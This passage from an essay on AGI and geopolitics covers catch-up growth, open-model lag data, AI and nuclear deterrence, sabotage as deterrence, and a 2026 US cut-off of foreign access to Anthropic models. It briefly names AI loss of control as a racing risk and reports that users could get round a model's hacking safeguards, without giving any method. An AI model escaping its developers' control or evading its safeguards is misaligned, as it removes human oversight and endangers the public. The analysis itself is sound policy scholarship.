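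Davidson is fairly convinced by the objection that followers can copy the leader. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by selling their services abroad. For example, German workers might follow an American AI's instructions to build advanced robots in German factories. Germany would then have the robots and could tax their makers. To prevent this, the US government would have to block sales that its own companies badly wanted to make. Davidson thinks a leader could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. A small group that had seized power or an American-led bloc that wanted to leave authoritarian states behind might attempt this.

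Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on the scenario *AI 2027*, disputes the point about copying in a LessWrong discussion of the essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*. He argues that people take months to buy a new product, take it apart and work out how to make it. If the leader's AI advances technology at a hundred times the normal speed, a six-month delay equals 50 years of ordinary progress, and the copy is obsolete by the time it is ready. He also expects leaks to stop, because few humans would know anything worth stealing.

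Davidson replies that copying should speed up too, since copiers would have AI of their own and would start with more clues than the inventor had. Kokotajlo imagines one country having superintelligence for months while the others have nothing close, whereas Davidson imagines followers whose AI is somewhat worse or who can rent the leader's. Davidson accepts that a six-month lag could be too much to overcome during an explosion in software. But he expects that explosion to end and followers to get AI that is about as good, perhaps while there are still years of factory-building ahead.

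Part of the dispute is about how fast machines can build more machines. Davidson gives the example of a single company that starts with $1 trillion of factories and equipment, while the rest of the world owns roughly $400 trillion. The company would pass the rest of the world after nine doublings, which would take nine months at one doubling a month, or nine years at one a year, his original estimate for the period just after AGI. The slower rate would give other countries much longer to copy the technology. He has since said that he finds faster doubling more plausible if an explosion in AI software comes first.

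Growth also depends on things that AI can't produce quickly. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, expect a country's AI capacity to follow an S-shaped curve, rising fast at first and flattening as electricity, water, chips or skilled workers run short. Foreign supplies can delay the flattening. If the leader's growth flattens first, followers can narrow the gap even if they never grow faster than the leader once did. The model is qualitative and gives no dates or quantities.

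Davidson agrees that growth must eventually end and that others would then catch up, unless the leader had used its lead to take something that can't be copied. His main example is resources in space, because less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country that produced 90 per cent of world output and claimed 90 per cent of the resources in space could make a temporary lead permanent.

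### How far behind the followers are

Nobody can yet measure a lead in AGI, but researchers can measure how quickly followers match today's frontier models. Open-weight models are a useful guide because any government with the hardware can run them, and Chinese companies make many of the best. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calculates that from January 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index of capabilities. An earlier Epoch AI calculation gave three months and about 7 points.

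The lag is longer on some tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months for cyber capabilities in its newest figure, from October 2026, and about seven months for a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly in a September figure. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek's own estimate was three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. Stanford's 2026 AI Index, however, concluded that the performance gap between American and Chinese models has effectively closed, according to State of AI.

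The choice of test explains some of this disagreement. Developers can tune a model to well-known public tests. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post that compares public tests with private ones, finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Correcting for this would turn Epoch's four months into nearly eight, close to CAISI's figure. The post adds that private testers often run Chinese models through outside providers, which may make the models perform worse.

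A lag of four to eight months is short compared with the four-year American monopoly on nuclear weapons. But the gap in capability also depends on how fast AI is improving, so a steady lag is reassuring only if progress doesn't speed up. If the best AI doubled in quality every year, a follower four months behind would face a leader 1.26 times as good. If it doubled every month, the leader would be 16 times as good.

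Even a small difference in quality can matter a lot if it determines which jobs AI can do at all. The newsletter Interconnects argues that closed models keep becoming able to do more valuable tasks, which leaves open models in "perpetual catch-up", though it expects open models to stay close in coding. A government that cheaply rents last year's AI may find it good enough for processing tax returns but much less so for cyber defence.

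The other two gaps need not narrow when the technology gap does. *Decisive Economic Advantage* gives the example of DeepSeek, whose efficient models narrowed the technology gap but not the American lead in infrastructure. In 2025 the United States had a fivefold lead over China in AI chip clusters, which is a hardware gap of 1.6 on the model's logarithmic scale. But China is good at building and deploying at scale, and Ding's history of industrial revolutions suggests that wide adoption can matter more than invention.

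The RAND model starts with one bloc ahead in all three respects, so it doesn't cover a split like this. But its equations imply that, in the development flywheel with plentiful hardware, a technology lead on one side would cancel out an equal deployment lead on the other. If one lead were larger, the country that held it would pull ahead, even if it had the worse models.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

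Most of the 100-fold gaps, and most of Kokotajlo's case, depend on AI accelerating the leader's own research. The evidence so far shows that AI does a growing share of the work, but not that each advance speeds up the next. For example, if coding took half the time of a research project, and the other half still went to choosing questions and waiting for experiments, the eightfold rise in coding output that Anthropic reports would make the whole project only 1.8 times as fast.

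The Council on Foreign Relations suggests that the American lead over China may be widening because American companies use AI to develop their next models. It points to two models announced in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which improved considerably on their predecessors. More chips or better training data could explain those improvements equally well.

Epoch's two averages provide a rough check. If American laboratories had AI that sped up their research and their rivals did not, open-weight models should be falling further behind. The gap did grow, from about 7 points to 8, but a change that small could simply reflect when companies happened to release their models.

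Research that speeds itself up would make λx positive only if it sped up the leader more than the follower, and companies that sell their best models abroad give foreign researchers the same tool. Sytsma allows for this when he sets the upper limit of λx. He starts from an estimate that AI software now improves at a rate of 1.4 a year in logarithms, equivalent to doubling the available computing power every six months. He supposes that automated research would make this four times as fast, which adds about 4.2 a year. He then assumes that half of that increase improves technology in general and that a quarter of the result remains after the follower copies the leader, which gives an upper limit of about 0.5.

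The assumption that a quarter of the advantage survives copying is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. If only a twentieth survived, the same calculation would give about 0.1. The model also misapplies the result, because the calculation gives an extra rate of growth for the leader, whereas λx multiplies the existing gap. The two are the same only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. The model makes the explosion faster than the estimate supports at larger gaps, and slower at smaller ones.

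How much of the advantage lasts depends on what companies and governments choose to share. Kokotajlo expects a company with superintelligence to keep its best system for itself and sell the second best. This would be slow to show up in published comparisons, because they cover only released models.

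## Whether a lead would give one state power over the others

A government can be far richer than its rivals and still be unable to tell them what to do. A lead in AGI would change who rules whom only if it gave the leading government power over the others, including those with nuclear weapons. Such a lead would be what Bostrom calls a "decisive strategic advantage" in *Superintelligence* (2014), meaning an advantage large enough to allow complete world domination.

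The argument that AI could give a state this advantage has four steps:

1. A lead in AI becomes a lead in weapons, cyber operations and intelligence.
2. The military lead is large enough to defeat every rival's defences, nuclear forces included.
3. The leading state uses its advantage, by force or by threat.
4. The result lasts, because the leader can stop anyone else from catching up.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, popularized the argument in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). In passages that Amadori and colleagues quote, he writes that a lead of only months could be decisive during an intelligence explosion. The leader would have superhuman hacking abilities and billions of drones, and older militaries would be "hopelessly outclassed" within years. He thinks the leader would have a decisive advantage even against nuclear weapons, because better sensors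 would improve missile defence and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), agree that a state with a monopoly on superintelligence could reshape world affairs on its own terms. They are less sure that any state would get that far, because they expect its rivals to intervene first. Both works are about superintelligence, so their conclusions don't necessarily apply to a government with several million competent AI workers. Both also assume that the leading state's AI does what that state wants.

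### Turning AGI into military power

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, a summary of a forecasting paper, claims that access to AI overwhelmingly determines geopolitical outcomes. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes's report for the Center for a New American Security, disagrees. Stokes assumes that AGI exists or is imminent and asks how the United States or China could gain or lose power from it. He thinks AGI would not automatically make a state dominant. The state would have to find valuable tasks that AGI could do more cheaply than the alternatives, and sometimes it would fail to turn AGI into power.

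Stokes proposes five mechanisms through which AGI could affect the balance of power: economic growth and productive capacity, influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, large-scale misalignment or loss of control, and political after-effects. Only one of the five is military, and loss of control would probably weaken the leading country. Political after-effects could strengthen or weaken it. For example, a country that got AGI first might be unable to threaten others if mass unemployment and riots then brought down its government.

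Armed forces usually take a long time to turn technology into usable power. The United States chose the builder of its F-35 fighter in 2001 and declared the first squadron ready for combat in 2015. AGI could greatly shorten the design work, but factories would still have to make the aircraft and crews would have to learn to use them. Organisation matters too. In 1940 France and its allies had about as many tanks as Germany, and many Allied tanks had thicker armour, but Germany had concentrated its tanks in fast divisions and equipped them with radios.

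Cyber operations and intelligence analysis need no new factories, so a government could put a better model to work on them within days. The first step of the argument is therefore strongest for software and weakest for ships, missiles and satellites, at least until robots can build those quickly. This weakens the rest of the argument, because a disarming attack on a nuclear power would need a lot of hardware.

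### What protects a nuclear state

A second strike is retaliation by a country that has already suffered a nuclear attack. If enough of its weapons would survive to do unacceptable damage, a country can deter an attacker with a larger arsenal. According to *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021), Britain and France built enough weapons to get through Moscow's missile defences and did not try to match Russia's numbers. Glaser's *The End of MAD* (mutual assured destruction) estimates that tens or low hundreds of weapons could do catastrophic, potentially society-destroying damage.

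The best-known case for doubting that AI will undermine nuclear deterrence is *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (2025), a *Foreign Affairs* essay by Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, they list three ways an attacker could defeat a second strike: destroy all of the rival's weapons at once, cut the communications that carry the order to retaliate, or shoot down the missiles the rival launches.

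Submarines are the hardest weapons to destroy. An attacker has to search tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and seawater blocks radar almost completely. Sound travels further, but modern submarines are very quiet. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that nuclear submarines are so hard to detect that they sometimes collide with each other. AI could help an attacker by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors, satellites and underwater drones. But the search would still need an enormous number of drones and sensors, some in waters where the defender could sabotage them. The defender could also use decoys and jamming. Russia and China keep many of their submarines close to home, where they are easier to protect.

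The United States became good at tracking Soviet submarines from the 1960s to the 1980s because they were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Such a temporary advantage could return. But a single missed submarine might carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker who found nine out of ten would still be exposed to retaliation. Winter-Levy cites an analysis by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least the next 20 years.

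Mobile launchers are large trucks that carry missiles and are hidden in tunnels or under bridges or netting. Aircraft hunted Iraq's mobile Scud launchers for weeks in the 1991 Gulf War, and a later US Air Force survey could not confirm that they had destroyed any. Sensors have improved greatly since then. The remaining difficulty is partly arithmetic. Suppose a country has 100 launchers and the attacker's chance of destroying each one doesn't depend on what happens to the others.

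| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

An attacker with a 99 per cent chance of destroying each launcher would therefore still face retaliation more often than not. The attacker's real odds could be worse, because the launchers' chances of survival are not independent. If the defender had learned how to fool the attacker's sensors, many launchers might survive together.

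An attack on communications could in principle disable every weapon without finding any of them, and this is where superhuman hacking would help most. But states have prepared for such an attack. Each new British prime minister writes letters telling submarine commanders what to do if a nuclear attack destroys the government, so cutting off London would not guarantee an attacker's safety. The Soviet Union built a "dead hand" system that could help launch its missiles after an attack on its leaders. Rendall and colleagues worry that weaker states that are losing ground will be drawn to automated launch decisions, so a better cyber weapon could make nuclear launches easier to trigger without making any state safe to attack.

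Missile defence might need to stop only the few missiles that escaped a first strike. If five escaped and the defence had a 90 per cent chance of stopping each one, it would have a 59 per cent chance of stopping them all. Rivals can also use decoys or build more missiles, and building more missiles has usually been cheaper than building more interceptors.

Nobody could rehearse the whole operation against the real target. Lalwani asks what a president would do if told that an AI system knew with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were. A president who acted on that claim would risk losing several cities if the system were wrong. In other fields, an AI might earn enough trust through a long record of being right, but it could have no such record here.

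### If the leader could build much faster

The doubts above rest partly on the assumption that rivals would have the time and money to respond. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, published in June 2026, questions this, arguing that by the mid-2030s AI-assisted research could make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and manufacture. A country with an AI lead could then quickly build sensors, strike weapons and defences that are unaffordable today, while a country with weaker AI struggled to build countermeasures.

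Suppose a rival pays $10 million to add a warhead or a convincing decoy, and the leader pays $50 million to stop it. The rival wins that race easily. If AI cuts the leader's costs to a tenth and leaves the rival's unchanged, the leader pays $5 million and wins. But if the rival's weaker AI halves its own costs to $5 million, they are level again. The outcome depends on the difference between the two sides' AI during construction, which could take years. Followers are currently months behind, so the leader would need either a much larger lead or one that lasted throughout construction.

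Construction on that scale would also be hard to hide, so a rival could see it and start responding before it was finished. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, pimpale's longer version of the AI Frontiers argument, lists possible counters that include a nuclear build-up, treaties, and attacks on the leader's chip supply and data centres. Some of these would be dangerous, but they make the leader less likely to finish undisturbed.

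Deterrence may be weaker than the doubters think even without AGI. *The Standstill Conundrum* argued in 2021 that widespread sensors and the analysis of huge amounts of data may expose mobile missiles and submarines. *The Erosion of Mutual Vulnerability* adds that accurate non-nuclear weapons can now threaten hardened silos. If deterrence is already weakening, less progress in AI would be needed to undermine it.

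The doubters' case is weakest if superintelligence arrives suddenly. Lalwani accepts that a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it in a short time, could change her answer. Winter-Levy allows that AI might invent methods nobody can anticipate. Rendall and colleagues report that James Fearon, a political scientist who works on nuclear strategy, thinks countermeasures could defeat such attacks and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures. But they suggest that people who speculate on this question might be like gorillas working out how humans could defeat them.

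The gorilla comparison is a good reason not to rule the possibility out, but a weak reason to expect it, since it would support any claim about what a superintelligence could do. A clever planner would still face the physical problems described above, and a president would still have to believe the plan would work. AGI at the level of good human experts seems unlikely to defeat a large nuclear arsenal within a few years. It is much harder to dismiss the possibility that a superintelligence could do so if it kept a wide lead through a decade of rapid construction.

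### How far threats would reach

Winter-Levy describes contests between nuclear states as a "balance of nerves". The side that cares more about an issue, and will run a higher risk of nuclear war over it, can prevail against a stronger opponent. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but the United States has limited leverage over Russia on issues that Russia's leaders consider vital. Threats to a nuclear state's territory or its regime's survival are the most likely to provoke escalation. A leading state with AGI might therefore win better trade terms from China but be unable to choose China's government.

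The United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949, but it could not make the Soviet Union leave eastern Europe, and the monopoly did not prevent the Soviet blockade of West Berlin in 1948. This was partly because the United States had only about a dozen bombs in 1947. A leader with a decisive advantage would not have such a shortage, but it would still need people or machines to run what it conquered, a task at which the United States failed in Vietnam and Afghanistan. Robot police directed by AGI could remove that problem, but the leader would need to have that technology as well.

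Most countries have no nuclear weapons, and nuclear deterrence protects them only if an ally would risk a war for them. The leading state could have overwhelming power over these countries well before it could disarm Russia or China. They might keep their seats at the United Nations but need the leading state's approval for important decisions. Eastern European states were formally independent during the Cold War, but Soviet troops intervened in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968 when governments there went further than Soviet leaders would accept. With that kind of control, the leading state would be ruling other countries rather than competing with them, even if its control did not extend to nuclear states and their allies.

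AI could also weaken powerful states. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, which summarises a 2025 volume of essays, reports a split between contributors who ask whether AGI will alter the nuclear balance and those who think it may mainly give many more people destructive capabilities. If a small state or a terrorist group could do enormous damage cheaply, a superpower would have more to fear from those it tried to dominate, but it might also have a stronger motive to dominate them.

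### Having the power and using it

A state that could dominate the world would not necessarily do so. For more than a century, the United States has been able to conquer Canada and has not tried. But that restraint depends on who governs. In 2025, President Trump repeatedly said that Canada should become the 51st state.

Aschenbrenner recommends a deal rather than conquest. Once the United States was clearly going to win, it would offer China and other adversaries a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in their affairs, in exchange for rules against the spread of superintelligence. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has described a related hope, which he calls an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep the upper hand. Amadori and colleagues note that people with such hopes don't confidently predict that democracies will reach superintelligence first.

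The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argues in *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security* that whoever controls the first superintelligence may gain enough power to block everyone else who wants one. He expects some people to be tempted to use it that way and to justify this by the fear that an adversary would do it first. A president who wanted only safety could reason that a rival's superintelligence might be unsafe or hostile, so the rival's programme has to stop, and that only a credible threat will stop it. States prevented from catching up would see this as domination, whatever the motive.

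It also matters who holds power inside the leading country. Amadori and colleagues doubt that the winner could count on staying politically stable, and Rendall and colleagues warn that an American monopoly could empower dictators at home. A faction that had used AI to seize its own government would have shown that it was unwilling to share power, so the country's earlier restraint would be weak evidence of the faction's plans.

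Whether the leader's power over other states would last depends on whether it keeps its monopoly on AGI. Bostrom uses the term "singleton" for a world with a single highest decision-maker that can prevent any threat to its supremacy. A leader could try to create one by forcing every other AI programme to close. Rendall and colleagues cite some analysts who expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. CNAS recommends that the United States prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first, and China could make the same preparations. Theft would not help, though, if the leader disarmed the thief before the stolen model was running.

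### Why the belief could cause a war

Governments act on what they expect, so the belief that a decisive advantage is possible could do harm even if it is false. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives the standard account of how. War is costly, so there is usually a deal that both sides would prefer to fighting. One reason they may fail to reach it is that a state about to become stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its strength later, which Fearon calls a commitment problem.

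Suppose two states share benefits worth 100 a year, now split equally, for the next ten years. A war today would settle the division for all ten years, and each state would have an even chance of winning everything. Each would also lose 50 from the fighting, whoever won. The state that is behind in AI can therefore expect 450 from attacking now (half of 1,000, minus 50). After one year, its rival will have an AI system that raises the rival's chance of victory to 95 per cent. Fighting over the remaining nine years would then bring the weaker state 45 on average, less than the 50 it would lose from the fighting, so it would have to accept any division, even one that gave it nothing.

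Even if the rival offered the weaker state the whole of the first year's 100, the weaker state would still do better by attacking. If the rival promised it 47 a year and kept the promise, the weaker state would end up with 470 and the rival with 530, while war would leave each with 450. But after the first year, nothing would make the rival keep the promise.

The weaker state doesn't even have to be sure that the AI will work. Suppose it puts the probability at p, and expects the equal split to continue if the AI fails. If it gets no special concessions, waiting is worth

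500 − 450p.

Attacking is better whenever p is above about 11 per cent, though if the AI would have failed, the war is unnecessary. The threshold is much higher when war is more destructive. If each side lost 400 in a war, p would have to exceed 89 per cent, and if each lost more than 450, attacking would never be better. A nuclear war would presumably cause losses that large.

Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's AI research, which looks harmless from outside. They add that policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that an attack might not destroy the rival's programme anyway. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme before its first test in 1964 and decided against it. Israel did bomb an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate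 with.

Rendall and colleagues do not rule out an attack. The United States accepted some risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and a state might do so again if it saw an intelligence explosion under way in a rival state. Taiwan makes an attack more likely because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims the island.

AI also makes it harder to judge who is ahead. Inspectors can count missiles and aircraft, but even a model's makers are unsure how capable it is. Two governments could each believe they would win a war, and one might not know that the other had already broken into its networks. Fear of a disarming strike could also lead governments to keep nuclear forces ready to launch faster. In Rodriguez's summary of the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy and Lalwani warn that AI could spur arms races, riskier postures and shorter response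 times even if deterrence survives.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the threat of attack could keep the peace. They argue that if any great power makes an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence, its rivals will sabotage the project. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. As Delaney summarises the reasoning in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, great powers will fear for their survival if a rival builds superintelligence alone, so they will stop it with cyberattacks on its data centres or, if necessary, physical strikes on its computing and energy supplies. Because every government can foresee this, none has much to gain from racing. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang claim that MAIM already describes the AI superpowers' position.

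Stokes considers similar measures for a United States that has fallen behind. In the CNAS report, as quoted in TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, he suggests that cyber sabotage might not provoke large-scale retaliation, and calls missiles and bombs the final and most dangerous option. The report recommends an exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene, although TechRadar's headline makes bombing sound like a plan.

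MAIM is less stable than nuclear deterrence, partly because no clear event marks the moment when an AI project becomes intolerable, whereas everyone can see a nuclear attack. Stokes divides the competition into four phases: both states pursue AGI, one is about to reach it, one has it, and both have it. He warns that these phases may blur together if nobody can observe AGI's arrival. If China drew the line at AI that does most of its own research and the United States drew it at a particular size of data centre, each could cross the other's line without knowing.

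Sabotage is also a smaller threat than nuclear retaliation, which would destroy the attacker's country. Sabotage might delay a project by months. A government that thought superintelligence would secure its future might accept that delay and try again with its computers spread across more sites, better hidden and deeper underground. Peter Wildeford and Delaney object to the plan in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025).

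The most serious difference between MAIM and nuclear deterrence may be timing. Nuclear powers deter each other by threatening to strike second, so neither gains by hurrying. The threat in MAIM works only if the follower strikes before the leader succeeds, and this is the same pressure that leads to preventive war in Fearon's account. A leader who expects sabotage has reason to finish quickly or to disable the saboteur first.

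Nuclear weapons also weaken the case for MAIM. If nuclear arsenals still deter reliably, bombing a nuclear state's data centres is extremely dangerous, and the follower has less need to do it because its own arsenal protects it. If AI is about to make arsenals unreliable, the follower has a much stronger reason to attack but may have little time. MAIM is most useful to a government that can't tell which of these is true, but such a government is also the most likely to make a mistake.

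MAIM could slow a race even if it worked imperfectly. A company's investors and a cautious president might hesitate over a project that a rival had threatened to attack. The threat would be more useful as a reason to negotiate than as a permanent way of keeping order.

### The risks of racing

Rendall and colleagues set out three dangers for a country that tries to reach AGI first: it may lose the race, start a war, or win and then lose control of the AGI. The first two are familiar from earlier arms races. The third could move international politics from anarchy to a hierarchy with no state at the top.

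The dangers make one another worse. Developing AGI is faster with little attention to safety, so a government that fears a rival's decisive advantage has a reason to take less care. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare this to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Officials who regard defeat as intolerable might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of their AI. If two governments each took an independent 10 per cent risk, the chance that at least one lost control would be 19 per cent.

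Aschenbrenner draws the opposite conclusion and wants the United States to get well ahead so that it can use part of its lead to work on safety at the critical time. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumes China would not attack first and that the United States could then intimidate or disarm it without unacceptable losses. They say he also assumes that an American government would choose to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign of such concern in the Trump administration.

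It is also unclear how large a lead would have to be before a government could use some of it to slow down. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, describes asking people in Washington how far ahead of China would be enough. Nobody had a clear answer, and the policies implied that a larger lead was always better. Amodei has written that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. A government that thinks any smaller lead might be fatal will never feel able to slow down.

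The belief that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance has influenced American policy for years, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt called for the Pentagon to spend five times as much on AI. The evidence that China holds the same belief is weaker. CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide Chinese AI work as it does Silicon Valley's. Rendall and colleagues see no obvious sign, at least in public, that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, but they think it may start if it becomes convinced that the Americans are racing.

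## Governments that depend on another country's AI

Most governments are not competing to build AGI. If it arrives, they will rent it from a company in another country or run a copy that someone else has published, so they have to worry about whether the supply will continue.

Governments that depend on foreign AI also have to worry about what the supplier can see. In 2019 the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman introduced the idea of "weaponized interdependence", which TRENDS's *The Compute Hierarchy* applies to AI. Much of the world's business passes through a few hubs, such as SWIFT, the messaging system for banks. Whoever controls a hub can watch its users (the panopticon effect) or shut some of them out (the chokepoint effect). A company that supplies AI to foreign ministries could do both. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable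 5* (2026) says the company keeps customers' data from that model for 30 days to investigate misuse. If a foreign government drafted its negotiating positions with the model, Anthropic would therefore hold a month of drafts, and an American court could order the company to produce them.

### The American cut-off of June 2026

The chokepoint effect has already been seen in practice. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but let only selected organisations use it. The Atlantic Council's *Mythos, not the Iran war, is the most significant geopolitical warning* cites reports that the model could find and exploit thousands of unknown software flaws by itself, including some in systems that banks and public utilities rely on. Central bankers and finance leaders who visited the Atlantic Council that month brought up Mythos in private as often as slow growth or debt. Their governments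 had reason to want the model, because it could help them find the flaws in their own systems before an attacker did. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., Carnegie Endowment, 2026) reports that Anthropic later extended access to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries.

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for a small group of trusted partners working on cyber defence. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both for every foreign national, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. An American official confirmed to reporters that the Commerce Department had issued the order as an export control, according to LBC's *Anthropic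 disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. The United States had used such controls for years on chips and chipmaking tools. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* that, by several accounts, this was the first one aimed at specific AI models.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

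Officials were concerned that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that other available models could already do what the reported technique had made Fable 5 do, and that applying the same standard to every company would stop almost all new releases. The company complied, but said it wanted the government's power to block unsafe models to be exercised through a transparent process set out in law.

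On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, agreed in a letter that Anthropic could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). A group of American organisations regained access first. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, nineteen days after the order. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had by then added a safeguard that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. It had also promised to give the government early access to important new models and their safeguards, report weaknesses quickly, and provide computing power for government research. Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026). When the controls ended, Anthropic was still discussing with the government how to extend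 access to Mythos 5 to its other partners, including the foreign ones.

OpenAI faced a similar restriction. It announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June but released it only to a small group, which *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* puts at around 20 government-approved organisations. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the government requested the limited release, while Winter-Levy and his colleagues say the government barred a public one. OpenAI added that this kind of process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from users and "global partners" who need them. The government later removed this restriction too.

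Foreign governments gained no new guarantee from the episode. Anthropic made its promises to the U.S. government. An executive order of 2 June had already directed officials to develop a framework for advanced AI. OpenAI hoped this work would lead to a repeatable process for releases, but such a process would mainly help American companies plan. In late October, Winter-Levy and his colleagues wrote that much of the world still depended on the "whims of the U.S. government" for access to frontier AI.

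Allies have begun to coordinate, though not specifically in response to the June order. In the autumn, 20 countries and the European Union, led by Norway and Finland, issued a joint statement calling for measures to control frontier models. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) notes that Britain did not sign, and that the statement is only a call to action. Canada's AI minister separately urged like-minded countries to form coalitions to build AI as well as govern it.

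### Access without control

The fifteen partner countries had done nothing to provoke the order, which treated their citizens like those of China or Russia. Being allies had helped these countries get access but did not prevent them from losing it. A contract with Anthropic could not protect them either, because the company had to obey its own government.

Ukraine had a similar experience with a private supplier. In 2022 its explosive sea drones lost their connection on the way to Russian warships off Crimea and washed ashore. Gupta (2026) writes in *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* that Elon Musk, whose company runs the Starlink satellite network, had decided not to activate the service there, and Ukraine could not compel him to.

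The June cut-off was still a mild test. Fable 5 was three days old, so no ministry had reorganised its work around it, and anyone who lost it could return to the model they had used the week before. There is also no agreement that these models are AGI. A government that had replaced half of its civil service with a foreign AGI would be in far more trouble after nineteen days without it. The order is good evidence that the United States can cut other countries off. But it came with no demand on them, so it provides little evidence about whether the United States would do so to make them change their policies.

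Washington has reasons not to cut off foreign access to American AI. When foreigners were cut off, an American company lost its American customers too, and some of its own engineers risked being locked out of their work. Each cut-off also gives customers a reason to look for alternatives. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* starts from the premise that the American lead gives only a narrow, probably shrinking, window for shaping how AI spreads. But this restraint depends on customers having alternatives, so it would be weakest if one country had an AGI that nobody else could match.

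### Four possible worlds

"Middle powers", such as France, India and South Korea, are states with real economic or diplomatic weight that do not build the leading AI models. Winter-Levy and his colleagues think these states' choices should depend on how fast frontier AI is progressing and on the "frontier premium", meaning how much better the best systems are than open-source or other cheap alternatives.

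Winter-Levy and his colleagues call the combination of fast progress and a large premium Chokepoint World. In this scenario, one company or a few have advanced systems that others cannot easily copy. Developers have learned to prevent distillation, which is training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. The United States keeps its lead in chips, and its security agencies push to restrict who can use the best models. Some allied governments might still get access, but the public would not. Winter-Levy and his colleagues advise middle powers to find a place in the AI supply chain, or some other form of interdependence, that would make Washington reluctant to exclude them.

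The names of the other three worlds suggest the remaining combinations of the two variables, and these variables largely determine what a government should do in each world.

| World | Progress | Frontier premium | Main problem for a state without frontier AI | Strategy that suits it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | The best systems pull away and their owner can withhold them | Hold something the owner needs |
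| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | Suppliers ration the best systems | Negotiate a place in the top tier |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Everyone gets powerful AI, including rivals and criminals | Reorganise the state and economy quickly, and build defences |
| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Competitors may use the same tools better | Spread AI widely and train people to work with it |

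A country can be in more than one of these worlds at once, because the premium may be small for processing tax returns and large for cyber defence. The June restrictions arose from concern about cyber capabilities, which a dependent state would find hardest to replace if it lost access.

Nobody knows which future is coming, so Winter-Levy and his colleagues look for strategies that work in several. They find supply-chain leverage valuable in almost every future, and most valuable in the dangerous ones. Where the right choice is unclear, they recommend keeping options open, gathering information and hedging against the worst outcomes. They also warn that waiting for certainty can leave a country worse off, and point to the success of Taiwan's early investment in semiconductors and China's in electric vehicles. But these examples leave out early investments that did poorly, such as Japan's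 Fifth Generation computer project, a large public investment in AI that began in 1982 and ended a decade later with little commercial success.

### Building a model, alone or together

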